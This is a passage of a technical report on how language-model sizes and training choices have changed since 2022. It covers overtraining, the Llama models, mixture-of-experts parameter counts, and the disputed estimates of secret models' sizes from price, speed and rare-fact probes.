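With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens give a reducible loss of 0.1567, of which 0.0815 comes from limited size and 0.0752 from limited text. Halving the model to 35 billion parameters raises the size term to 0.1037. To keep the total the same, the text term must fall to 0.0530, which takes 2.6 times as much text, or 3.65 trillion tokens.

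Training the smaller model takes 7.66 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 5.88 × 10²³, or 30 percent more, but the model then uses 2 × 35 billion, or 70 billion, fewer FLOP for each token it serves. These savings equal the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A service that handles 10 billion tokens a day would reach that total in a little over eight months.

The same calculation for other sizes shows how quickly the price of shrinking rises.

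| Parameters | Tokens needed for the same loss | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Break-even against 70 billion (served tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 6.2 × 10²³ | 0.9 trillion |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 2.5 trillion |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 810 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 14 trillion |
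| 15 billion | 76 trillion | 5,100 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 57 trillion |

For a developer who expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, the 35-billion-parameter model is close to the best choice. It uses 26 percent less lifetime compute than the 70-billion-parameter model, while the 20-billion-parameter model would use more than either. A model with fewer than about 10.7 billion parameters can't match the 70-billion-parameter model's loss with any amount of training text, because its limited size alone adds more than 0.1567 to the loss.

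### Money instead of FLOP

Sardana and colleagues considered a similar case, in which a model as good as a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter one serves about 10 trillion tokens, and found a compute saving of only 12 percent. They used DeepMind's original constants, which call for 4.26 trillion training tokens at that size, so training made up a larger share of the total.

The saving was much larger in dollars. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip spends most of that time fetching parameters from memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50 percent of their peak speed in training and when reading prompts, but only 1 percent when generating answers. Under these assumptions, the cheapest model had 21.5 billion parameters and trained on 27 trillion tokens. It cut the combined cost of training and use by 54 percent, from $51.5 million to $23.8 million.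 That probably overstates the saving, because the 1 percent figure is at the low end of what they report and a busy service can use its chips better by handling many requests at once.

This depends on small models continuing to learn from very long training. To check, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. With longer training, loss kept falling and average accuracy on a broad set of tests rose. However, only the smallest model was trained on 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the 6-billion-parameter model was trained on just 20.

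They took the steady improvement as evidence against De Vries's suggestion that a model below about 30 percent of the compute-optimal size can never catch up. The improvement is weak evidence, because a loss can keep falling and still level off above the target. The formula does imply a minimum size, but with the corrected constants that minimum is closer to 15 percent for a model as good as Chinchilla.

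When Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much longer runs gained from added text. The last two rows of the table above therefore probably understate how much text a developer would need.

### From LLaMA to Llama 3

Meta had already acted on the argument. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) objected that the 2022 rule "disregards the inference budget" and set out to train the best models for a range of such budgets. They noted that a 10-billion-parameter model would be trained on 200 billion tokens under the rule, but that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

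| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | February 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 4.0 × 10²² |
| LLaMA 13B | February 2023 | 13 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10²² |
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 286 | 8.4 × 10²² |
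| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

LLaMA 13B beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters and a quarter of the training compute, and it could run on a single GPU. Better training text and improvements to the transformer design probably contributed to this result along with overtraining, because the corrected formula gives LLaMA 13B a higher reducible loss than GPT-3 (0.231 against 0.191).

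Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, considered that amount a good trade-off between performance and cost, and saw no sign that any of the models had stopped improving. Meta (2024) raised the figure to 15 trillion for Llama 3, though it estimated that about 200 billion tokens would have been compute-optimal for the 8-billion-parameter model. Meta acknowledged that a larger model could reach the same performance with less training compute, but explained that people generally prefer smaller models because they run more efficiently (quoted in Interconnects, *Llama 3*).

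The largest model in the series stayed much closer to the 2022 rule. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the 405-billion-parameter model as approximately compute-optimal by Meta's own scaling laws, which evidently put the optimum somewhat above 20 tokens per parameter. Meta deliberately trained the smaller models for much longer than was compute-optimal.

Training compute could therefore rise steeply while model size stayed the same. Llama 3 70B used 7.5 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, with the same number of parameters. Under the 2022 rule, that increase would have made the model 2.7 times as large, or about 190 billion parameters. From LLaMA 7B to Llama 3 8B, compute grew 18-fold while size grew by about a fifth.

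The small models improved a great deal. On MMLU, an exam-style test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.4 percent, against 68.9 percent for Llama 2 70B. The comparison is uneven because only the newer model was fine-tuned. Meta attributes the improvement to the quality and variety of its training text as well as to longer training. The two models used similar amounts of training compute, but the newer one needs about a ninth as much compute per token when in use.

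Other developers did the same. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* lists 1 trillion training tokens for MPT-7B and 1.5 trillion for Falcon-7B, roughly 140 and 210 per parameter. Google trained Gemma 7B on 6 trillion tokens and Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion, both close to 900 per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes it as routine for developers to release models in several sizes and overtrain the small ones.

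### Learning from a larger model

Besides training a small model for longer on web text, developers can improve it through distillation, which trains it to imitate a larger model. Ordinary training shows the small model only which token came next in a passage. A larger model can supply probabilities for every possible next token, so the small model also learns which alternatives were plausible. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B partly in this way, using the scores that the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models gave to each possible token, according to *AdditiveLLM* (2025), a paper that applied the small model to defects in 3D printing.

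A simpler method is to train the small model on text written by the large one. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models after their main training. In December 2024, Epoch AI's Ege Erdil thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, though neither company had confirmed it.

Distillation still requires someone to train the large model that the small one imitates, but it lets a company serve its customers a smaller model than the largest one it trains.

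Developers can also use compute to generate synthetic data, which is training text produced by models. A 405-billion-parameter model uses about 810 billion FLOP to generate one token, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on that token takes 48 billion FLOP. Generating the text therefore takes about 17 times as much compute as training on it, and more if the developer discards the worse attempts. Erdil pointed out that a developer could raise the total compute behind a model this way without changing its size or its number of training tokens.

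### Long reasoning and repeated attempts

Since late 2024, many models have written out long chains of reasoning before answering. Erdil gave the example of a model that generates 10 reasoning tokens for each token the user sees. Such a model must generate 11 trillion tokens in all to produce 1 trillion tokens of visible answers. In the Chinchilla example, serving 11 trillion tokens would be more than enough to justify the 35-billion-parameter model, but 1 trillion would not.

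Speed also matters more when a model generates thousands of hidden tokens before it answers, because the user has to wait for them, whereas a chatbot without hidden tokens seems fast enough if it writes as fast as a person reads. Smaller models shorten the wait because they generate tokens faster.

Some systems also attempt a problem many times. Roberts and colleagues studied this with 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, and gave every model the same inference budget, so smaller models got more attempts. In one comparison, two models had the same training compute. The 37-million-parameter model was trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter and could make about 27 attempts, while the 455-million-parameter model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and could make about two attempts. On LAMBADA, the last-word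 test, the smaller model solved 49.9 percent of the problems and the larger one 27.3 percent. Overtrained models did better on all eight tasks, although on some of them both models solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems.

Counting any correct attempt as a success favors small models. This measure suits code, where a program can test each attempt, but a user who gets 27 answers to a legal question still has to work out which one is right. Roberts and colleagues also extrapolate their result to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, hundreds of thousands of times larger than any they tested.

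Erdil expected larger models to have the advantage when inference budgets are large. A small model may fail to follow a long argument or recognize a complex pattern no matter how many tokens it generates, so a larger model could make better use of the same budget. He did not expect the leading models to keep shrinking, both for this reason and because the jump in demand after GPT-4 was unlikely to recur.

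### The limits of overtraining

Meta found that its Llama 3 models improved "log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens, meaning each doubling of the training text produced roughly the same gain. Each gain therefore takes twice as much added text as the one before.

Very long training can also make a model harder to adapt. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, after fine-tuning both to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers' explanation is that long training makes a model's parameters more sensitive to any later change. Roberts and colleagues found a milder effect. After fine-tuning, the best amount of overtraining was somewhat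 lower, but still above what the 2022 rule recommends, and overtrained models still beat compute-optimal ones on all three tasks tested. Both results come from small models, so they do not show when the problem would begin at 8 or 70 billion parameters.

Developers also often shrink a model by rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 8 or 4, which reduces an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 gigabytes to 8 or 4. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports that this rounding does more damage the longer a model has trained, and less to larger models trained on the same amount of text. Past some point, extra training makes the rounded model worse because the added damage exceeds the gain. This weakens the cost estimate by Sardana and colleagues, who assumed that 8-bit storage would not reduce quality even at more than 1,000 tokens per parameter.

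Developers can instead train a model at low precision from the start. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) treats such a model as having fewer effective parameters. It multiplies the parameter count N by a factor that approaches 1 as the bits per parameter increase. Its experiments used at most about 60 tokens per parameter, so they do not cover heavy overtraining.

The supply of text limits large models long before small ones. At Llama 3 8B's ratio, a 405-billion-parameter model would need about 760 trillion tokens, roughly 50 times what Meta used. Good text runs short first, and even for a 1.4-trillion-token run in 2023, Touvron and colleagues trained on their books and Wikipedia articles more than twice. Sardana and colleagues assumed that a developer has all the text it needs.

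If a developer runs out of text, D cannot grow. By the formula C = 6ND, a tenfold increase in training compute then means a tenfold larger model, unless the developer repeats text or pays for synthetic data. A shortage of text would therefore push model sizes up again.

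## What has happened to published model sizes since 2022?

Published dense models have hardly grown since Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters in April 2022. Mixture-of-experts models have grown much more. DeepSeek V3 had 671 billion total parameters at the end of 2024. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had 2.78 trillion in July 2026, although it uses only 104 billion of them for any one token. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of their leading models, so these figures leave out most of the best systems.

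### Dense models

PaLM appeared within days of the 2022 compute-optimal result, too late for Google to use it. Google trained the model on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best model size for that much compute would have been about 145 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, used 15 times as much compute as PaLM but had three-quarters as many parameters.

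Meta chose 405 billion by repeating the fixed-budget method of Hoffmann and colleagues. According to the Llama 3 paper, it trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, and found the number of tokens that gave the lowest loss for each budget. It then fitted a power law to those numbers:

D = 0.29 × C^0.53

For the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta planned to spend, the fit gave 16.55 trillion tokens and 402 billion parameters.

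That budget was 3,800 times larger than the largest experiment's, so small changes in the exponent matter. The published constants give only about 10.5 trillion tokens, which would leave enough compute for a model of roughly 600 billion parameters. An exponent of about 0.538 gives 16.55 trillion, so Meta presumably used more exact values than it published. Meta also found that the loss became less sensitive to model size near the optimum as budgets grew, so a moderate error would have raised the loss only slightly.

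If tokens grow as C^0.538, parameters grow as C^0.462. Llama 2 70B used about a forty-fifth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and for that budget the fit gives a best size of about 69 billion parameters. Meta's largest model therefore grew almost sixfold in a year while staying close to the compute-optimal size, which increases with the budget, as the 2022 rule implied.

Only one dense language model larger than PaLM seems to have become public since. In 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and China Telecom released Tele-FLM-1T, which has a trillion parameters. They grew it in stages from a 52-billion-parameter model and trained it at full size for only a small part of its training, so it is more a demonstration than a finished product. Meta switched to mixture-of-experts designs with Llama 4 in 2025.

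### Mixture-of-experts models

| Model | Developer | Announced | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | yes |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | April 2025 | about 2 trillion | 288 billion | 14% | no |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | yes |
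| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | yes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5.2% | yes |
| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 2.4% | promised |

When a model's weights are published, anyone can check its parameter count by downloading the files and counting the numbers in them. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth while it was still training and used it to teach the smaller Llama 4 models, but postponed its release and has not published the weights. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, has sold access to M4 since December 3 and hopes to publish its weights within a few weeks, after safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026).

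Before Kimi K3, the largest Chinese models had 1.6 trillion total parameters. Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* names two of that size, LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that within days of Kimi K3's launch, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights too.

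Growth then paused with Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters as Kimi K3, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights came out in early November.

The choices of one developer, Moonshot AI, account for much of this record. The company claims in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that its models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. That matches the time between the releases of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only if we exclude Switch-C, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model whose weights Google had published years earlier.

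Total parameter counts had passed a trillion before 2025. In October 2021, Alibaba announced M6-10T, which had 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3. Since then, the amount of computation per token has changed more than the total number of parameters. Kimi K3 does about 70 times as much arithmetic per token as Switch-C, which did about as much as a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters.

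Active counts mostly stayed in the tens of billions. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* gives 32 billion for a later version of Kimi K2, slightly fewer than DeepSeek V3 had, although its total count was about 50% larger. Stanciuc (2026) reported 52 billion for Mistral Large 4 in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Kimi K3 was an exception, with more than three times Kimi K2's active count a year later, and Behemoth would have been an earlier one.

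Developers keep the active share low by using many small experts. In Kimi K3, the router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, or 1.8 percent. The active share of the whole model is higher, at 3.7 percent, because every token also passes through the attention blocks and other shared parts.

### What each count costs

A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, and its active count determines how much arithmetic it does per token. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese guide to Moonshot's training of Kimi K3, calculates that one copy of the model's weights takes about 5.56 terabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. The table applies the same calculation to other models and assumes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

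| Model | Kind | Memory for weights at 16 bits | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | dense | 0.35 terabytes | 350 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | dense | 0.81 terabytes | 810 billion |
| DeepSeek V3 | mixture-of-experts | 1.34 terabytes | 74 billion |
| Kimi K3 | mixture-of-experts | 5.56 terabytes | 208 billion |
| MiniMax M4 | mixture-of-experts | 5.48 terabytes | 132 billion |

Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does about 40 percent less arithmetic per token. A dense model of Kimi K3's size would do 27 times as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K3.

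The idle experts still have to be in memory because the router might choose any of them for the next token. A busy service also processes many tokens at once. Each token uses very few experts, but different tokens use different ones, so very few experts are idle across the whole service. If a router chose experts evenly and at random, a batch of 256 tokens would use about 99 percent of the 896 experts in a layer.

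Rounding the parameters reduces the memory needed to run a model. NVIDIA (2026) lists Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights, which reduces the memory for its weights from 5.56 terabytes to roughly 1.4, and tested the model on eight GB300 chips. Mistral released a rounded version of Large 4 that fits on four NVIDIA B200 or B300 GPUs. Training Kimi K3 at the 20 bytes per parameter that Megatron-Turing NLG needed would take about 56 terabytes, the memory of some 700 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

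Memory can therefore limit a model's total parameter count before computing power does. MiniMax said its biggest constraint in developing M4 was high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside an AI chip. This memory is scarce in China. MiniMax's engineers shrank the cache, the intermediate data a model keeps for each token it has processed, to a quarter of its previous size and moved most of it to ordinary storage drives. Both changes free high-bandwidth memory for more parameters.

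Total and active parameter counts together do not determine what a model costs to run. M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have nearly equal totals, and Kimi's active count is 1.6 times M4's, but Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens, about three times MiniMax's $3.10. In MiniMax's own comparison, M4 on a Huawei chip also produced three times as many tokens as Kimi K3.1 did on GB300. Infobae's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026) cautions that the comparison drew partly on outside data and used different models and settings, so it does not show that the Huawei chip is better.

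A published size no longer lets outsiders calculate training compute. The formula C = 6ND estimates compute (C) from the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, which with 37 billion active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can count Kimi K3's parameters, but Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used, so outsiders can't calculate the model's training compute this way.

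### Two reports of a plateau

Two organizations surveyed the whole field in 2026 and found that growth had nearly stopped. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows reported parameter counts staying near 1 trillion for three years. It bases this on a chart of individual models from Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable ones, and gives no growth rate.

Stanford HAI took its copy of the data on February 12, 2026, before DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and M4 existed. Counting only disclosed sizes, the same chart would now end well above 1 trillion parameters. The report describes a 32-billion-parameter model as having nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, which implies that Grok 4 has almost 3 trillion. "Near 1 trillion" is therefore a loose description even of 2025.

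The market research firm Omdia found that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown by only about 5 percent a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Electronic Specifier reported these figures in *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*, and Cyprus Mail carried them in April 2026. Neither article explains which models Omdia counted, whether it mixed dense and mixture-of-experts models, or how it handled models whose sizes are secret.

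These choices decide the answer, as they did for 2019 to 2021. The table gives the growth between several pairs of published models.

| From | To | Months | Total growth | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG (dense) | Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 33 | 0.76-fold | −9% |
| M6-10T (mixture-of-experts) | Kimi K3 (mixture-of-experts) | 57 | 0.28-fold | −24% |
| Wu Dao 2.0 (mixture-of-experts) | Kimi K3 (mixture-of-experts) | 61 | 1.6-fold | +10% |
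| Megatron-Turing NLG (dense) | Kimi K3 (mixture-of-experts) | 57 | 5.2-fold | +42% |
| DeepSeek V3 (mixture-of-experts) | Kimi K3 (mixture-of-experts) | 19 | 4.1-fold | +145% |

Omdia's 5 percent figure is plausible if measured from the giant mixture-of-experts models of 2021 to spring 2026. It fits the following months poorly, because the largest published total rose from 1.6 to 2.78 trillion parameters. The last row shows rapid growth, but it starts from a model far smaller than the largest of 2021. Growth in every row is far below the ninefold yearly rate of 2019 to 2021.

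Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell attributes much of the slowdown to agents, systems in which a model uses other software for part of a task. That software runs on ordinary processors, which are cheaper than GPUs, so developers can improve results without enlarging the model. This may have held model sizes down recently, but such agents were not widely used in 2022, so they cannot explain why growth slowed then.

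Omdia also found that the models people call "small" are growing, with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters replacing those of around 100 million, a roughly hundredfold increase. The average size of published models could therefore rise even if the largest stayed the same size.

### What a flat line can hide

Suppose three developers publish model sizes of 100, 300 and 1,000 billion parameters. A year later each has doubled the size of its model, but the developer of the largest has stopped publishing its model's size. The largest published size falls from 1,000 billion to 600 billion entirely because of this change in disclosure, although every model has grown.

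Something like this has happened since 2023. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic produced 38 of the 95 notable models that the AI Index counts for 2025, and all three withhold the sizes of their most expensive models. Developers offered 45 of the 95 through an API, which lets customers send text to a model without receiving its weights. Stanford HAI, which publishes the index, warns that the flat line probably understates growth because of such missing figures.

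Meanwhile, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the best size for a dense model would grow 2.2-fold a year. Developers can instead spend the added compute on more text, synthetic data or further training after the main run, so rising compute makes larger models likely but does not prove that anyone built them. The compute figures for secret models are also estimates, which Epoch AI bases on hardware or model design where it can and otherwise on benchmark scores.

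Developers who still publish model sizes are probably not representative of those who don't. They have reason to choose models that other people can run, and many are Chinese companies with limited access to advanced chips. Both factors would tend to make their models smaller than those of the leading American laboratories. But a company that serves hundreds of millions of people saves more by shrinking its model than one that gives the weights away. Outsiders cannot tell from the published sizes which effect is stronger, and they have to estimate the sizes of GPT-4, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models from other evidence.

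## How large are the models whose sizes are secret?

The leading secret models probably have between about 1 and 10 trillion total parameters, and the evidence does not narrow that range much. Elon Musk has disclosed sizes for his company xAI's Grok models, but his figure for one of them conflicts with an earlier published one. Nearly every other number is either an estimate calculated from evidence such as prices or test answers, or a rumor with unnamed sources or none. Even the estimates disagree widely. Two analyses of the same test answers put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion and 1.5 trillion parameters.

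### GPT-4

OpenAI published the sizes of GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, but not GPT-4's. In June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release, the programmer George Hotz, who did not work at OpenAI, claimed on a podcast that the model combined eight parts with 220 billion parameters each, for a total of 1.76 trillion, usually rounded to 1.8 trillion. SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers the chip industry, also described a mixture-of-experts model with more than 1 trillion parameters in its report *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, citing "many sources" without naming them.

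SemiAnalysis supported its account of GPT-4's design with a calculation that outsiders can check. To generate a token, the chips must read from memory every parameter that the token uses, and in a dense model each token uses all of them. Eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs can read about 27 terabytes a second. A dense model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so these GPUs could generate at most 13 tokens a second for one user. SemiAnalysis thought the fastest readers need about 33. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips, for 6 cents per thousand tokens. SemiAnalysis concluded that each token used only some of GPT-4's parameters.

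This is a good reason to think a model of that size would not be dense, but it does not show that GPT-4 is that large. By SemiAnalysis's own figures, eight H100s could serve a dense model of around 300 billion parameters fast enough, so GPT-4's speed is also consistent with a much smaller dense model.

People use the figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 because it is specific and nobody has published a better one. Epoch AI treats it as the model's size without giving a source. OpenAI has never confirmed it, so it is still a rumor, though a better-supported one than the 100-trillion figure of 2021. Hotz and SemiAnalysis agree on the design and rough scale, but they may have got their information from the same people.

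### Estimating size from price and speed

In December 2024, Epoch AI's Ege Erdil used prices and speeds to estimate the sizes of newer models. When a company's chips read a parameter from memory, they can use it for many customers' requests at once, which lowers the cost of each request. But each added request also adds some work, so everyone's answers arrive more slowly. The company therefore has to trade speed against price. With a smaller model, it can offer service that is both faster and cheaper.

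Suppose a company rents eight GPUs at $3 an hour each and sells output at $10 per million tokens. To cover the rent, it must generate 2.4 million tokens an hour, or about 670 a second. If each user receives 100 tokens a second, the GPUs have to serve about seven users at once. If the model is too large for the GPUs to generate tokens that fast, the company would lose money on it.

Erdil used an internal Epoch AI cost model to calculate which combinations of price and speed were possible for GPT-4, and for scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 an hour. He then compared these with the combinations customers could buy.

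| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 | 1.8 trillion (rumored) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to 55 | $30 | no estimate |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 100 to 150 | $10 | about 200 billion (estimated) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion (estimated) |

OpenAI needed a model much smaller than GPT-4 to serve GPT-4o comfortably at more than 100 tokens a second. After allowing for a profit margin, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 225 billion parameters, which he rounded to 200 billion. He warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, so the true figure might be from 100 to 400 billion.

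Erdil's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is looser. He called 400 billion parameters a reasonable guess and gave no separate margin of error. With a very efficient setup, Anthropic could perhaps have served even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money. But Erdil assumed that Anthropic made a substantial profit, which implies a smaller model. He also noted that Sonnet stayed fast on inputs of 100,000 tokens.

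The main weakness is that Erdil modeled the new systems as smaller versions of GPT-4, with the same share of parameters active for each token. Speed depends heavily on the number of active parameters, and that share can be much lower. Kimi K2 uses only about 3 percent of its parameters for each token. If OpenAI used a similarly low share in GPT-4o, the model could have well over 200 billion parameters in total and run at the same speed. Outsiders also have to guess OpenAI's profit margin, how many requests it processes together, and how far it has rounded the parameters to save memory.

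Erdil applied the same reasoning to a model of about 100 trillion parameters, roughly 50 times GPT-4's rumored size. He thought 2024 hardware could run it at 10 to 20 tokens a second for about $3,000 per million output tokens, or 300 times GPT-4o's price. At that price, he thought, using the model would cost almost as much as hiring a person. He expected models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters to get most of the business by reasoning for longer, though he called this speculation.

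### Estimating size from rare facts

A second method tests how many obscure facts a model knows. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but has to store the year a particular college opened. Identifying one year out of about 500 takes 9 bits, and earlier studies found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter. A model that knows more rare facts should therefore have more parameters. Unlike price and speed, the number of facts a model knows depends more on its total parameters than on its active ones, because the facts are spread across all the experts.

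Bojie Li is the chief scientist of Pine AI, a start-up that makes an AI assistant. His test has 1,400 questions, split evenly into seven tiers of difficulty. One easy question is who composed the ballet *Giselle*. A harder one is when National Pingtung University of Education was founded, and many of the hardest ask for a little-known computer scientist's specialty, along with a paper or colleague. Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing ability. Each question belongs to the tier of the weakest model that could answer it, and the last tier holds the questions that none of the six could answer.

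In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1 point. Li gave the test to 89 open-weight models, whose sizes are known, and fitted a line to their average scores:

score = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

N is the total number of parameters in billions. A model with ten times the parameters scores about 15 percentage points higher. To estimate a secret model's size, Li solved the equation for N:

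N = 10^((score − 0.132) / 0.147)

GPT-5.5 scored 0.718, which gives an estimate of about 9.7 trillion parameters. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 trillion. Li gave each model a 90 percent range from one third to three times the estimate, or 3.2 to 29 trillion for GPT-5.5.

The exponent makes these estimates very sensitive to the score. One more percentage point would raise GPT-5.5's estimate by 17 percent, to 11.3 trillion parameters. The largest open-weight model in the fit had 1.6 trillion parameters, and the line gives a score of 0.603 for that size. GPT-5.5's estimate is 9.7 trillion only because its score is 11.5 points higher than that, in a range where Li had no models of known size.

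The estimates also depended on whether a model reasoned before answering. According to Benjamin and Lawrence, who re-analyzed the study soon after it appeared, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at 2.4 trillion parameters when it answered directly and 5.3 trillion when it reasoned first, although its parameters were the same. The original study generally reported the higher figure.

### A correction from 9.7 to 1.5 trillion

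Benjamin and Lawrence (whom Li credits by their usernames, Sturb and LawrenceC) published their re-analysis, *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, on the forum LessWrong. They reran Li's code and found that it raised every negative tier score to zero, although his paper said that a model's score in a tier could fall below zero if it gave enough wrong answers.

Removing the floor mattered most for small models, which guess a lot and are usually wrong. Models with fewer than a billion parameters scored around 0.05 with the floor at zero and around −0.39 without it. Models with more than 500 billion parameters fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. The fitted line therefore became about twice as steep, so the same gain in score implied a smaller increase in size.

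They also removed 131 doubtful questions, although their counts by category add up to 133. About a quarter of the questions on researchers used a name that two or more well-cited people share. The answer to one geography question placed Cape Simpson in Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also have capes of that name. Another answer gave Dan Suciu's field as programming languages, though his best-known work is on databases, so a model that answered "databases" lost a point.

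With both changes, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence warned readers not to trust this number either. They presented it as evidence that the method gives unreliable sizes, and said they were quite uncertain how large GPT-5.5 is.

Li replied that he and his AI tools had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review. He then tried different penalties for wrong answers, with and without the floor, and fitted the line either to all open-weight models or only to mixture-of-experts ones. His estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and he concluded that "no single point estimate is honest."

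He had originally chosen the settings that best fitted the open-weight models, but a good fit to those models does not guarantee accurate estimates for the secret ones. Benjamin and Lawrence found that a penalty of a quarter of a point fitted the open-weight models even better, yet gave estimates for the secret models that seemed to them much too low.

Li has since revised the paper. Wrong answers now score zero, the same as refusals, so the floor makes no difference. He also dropped 89 doubtful questions and fitted the line to 93 models. The table gives the three sets of estimates in trillions of parameters, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

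| Model | Li, first version | Benjamin and Lawrence | Li, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
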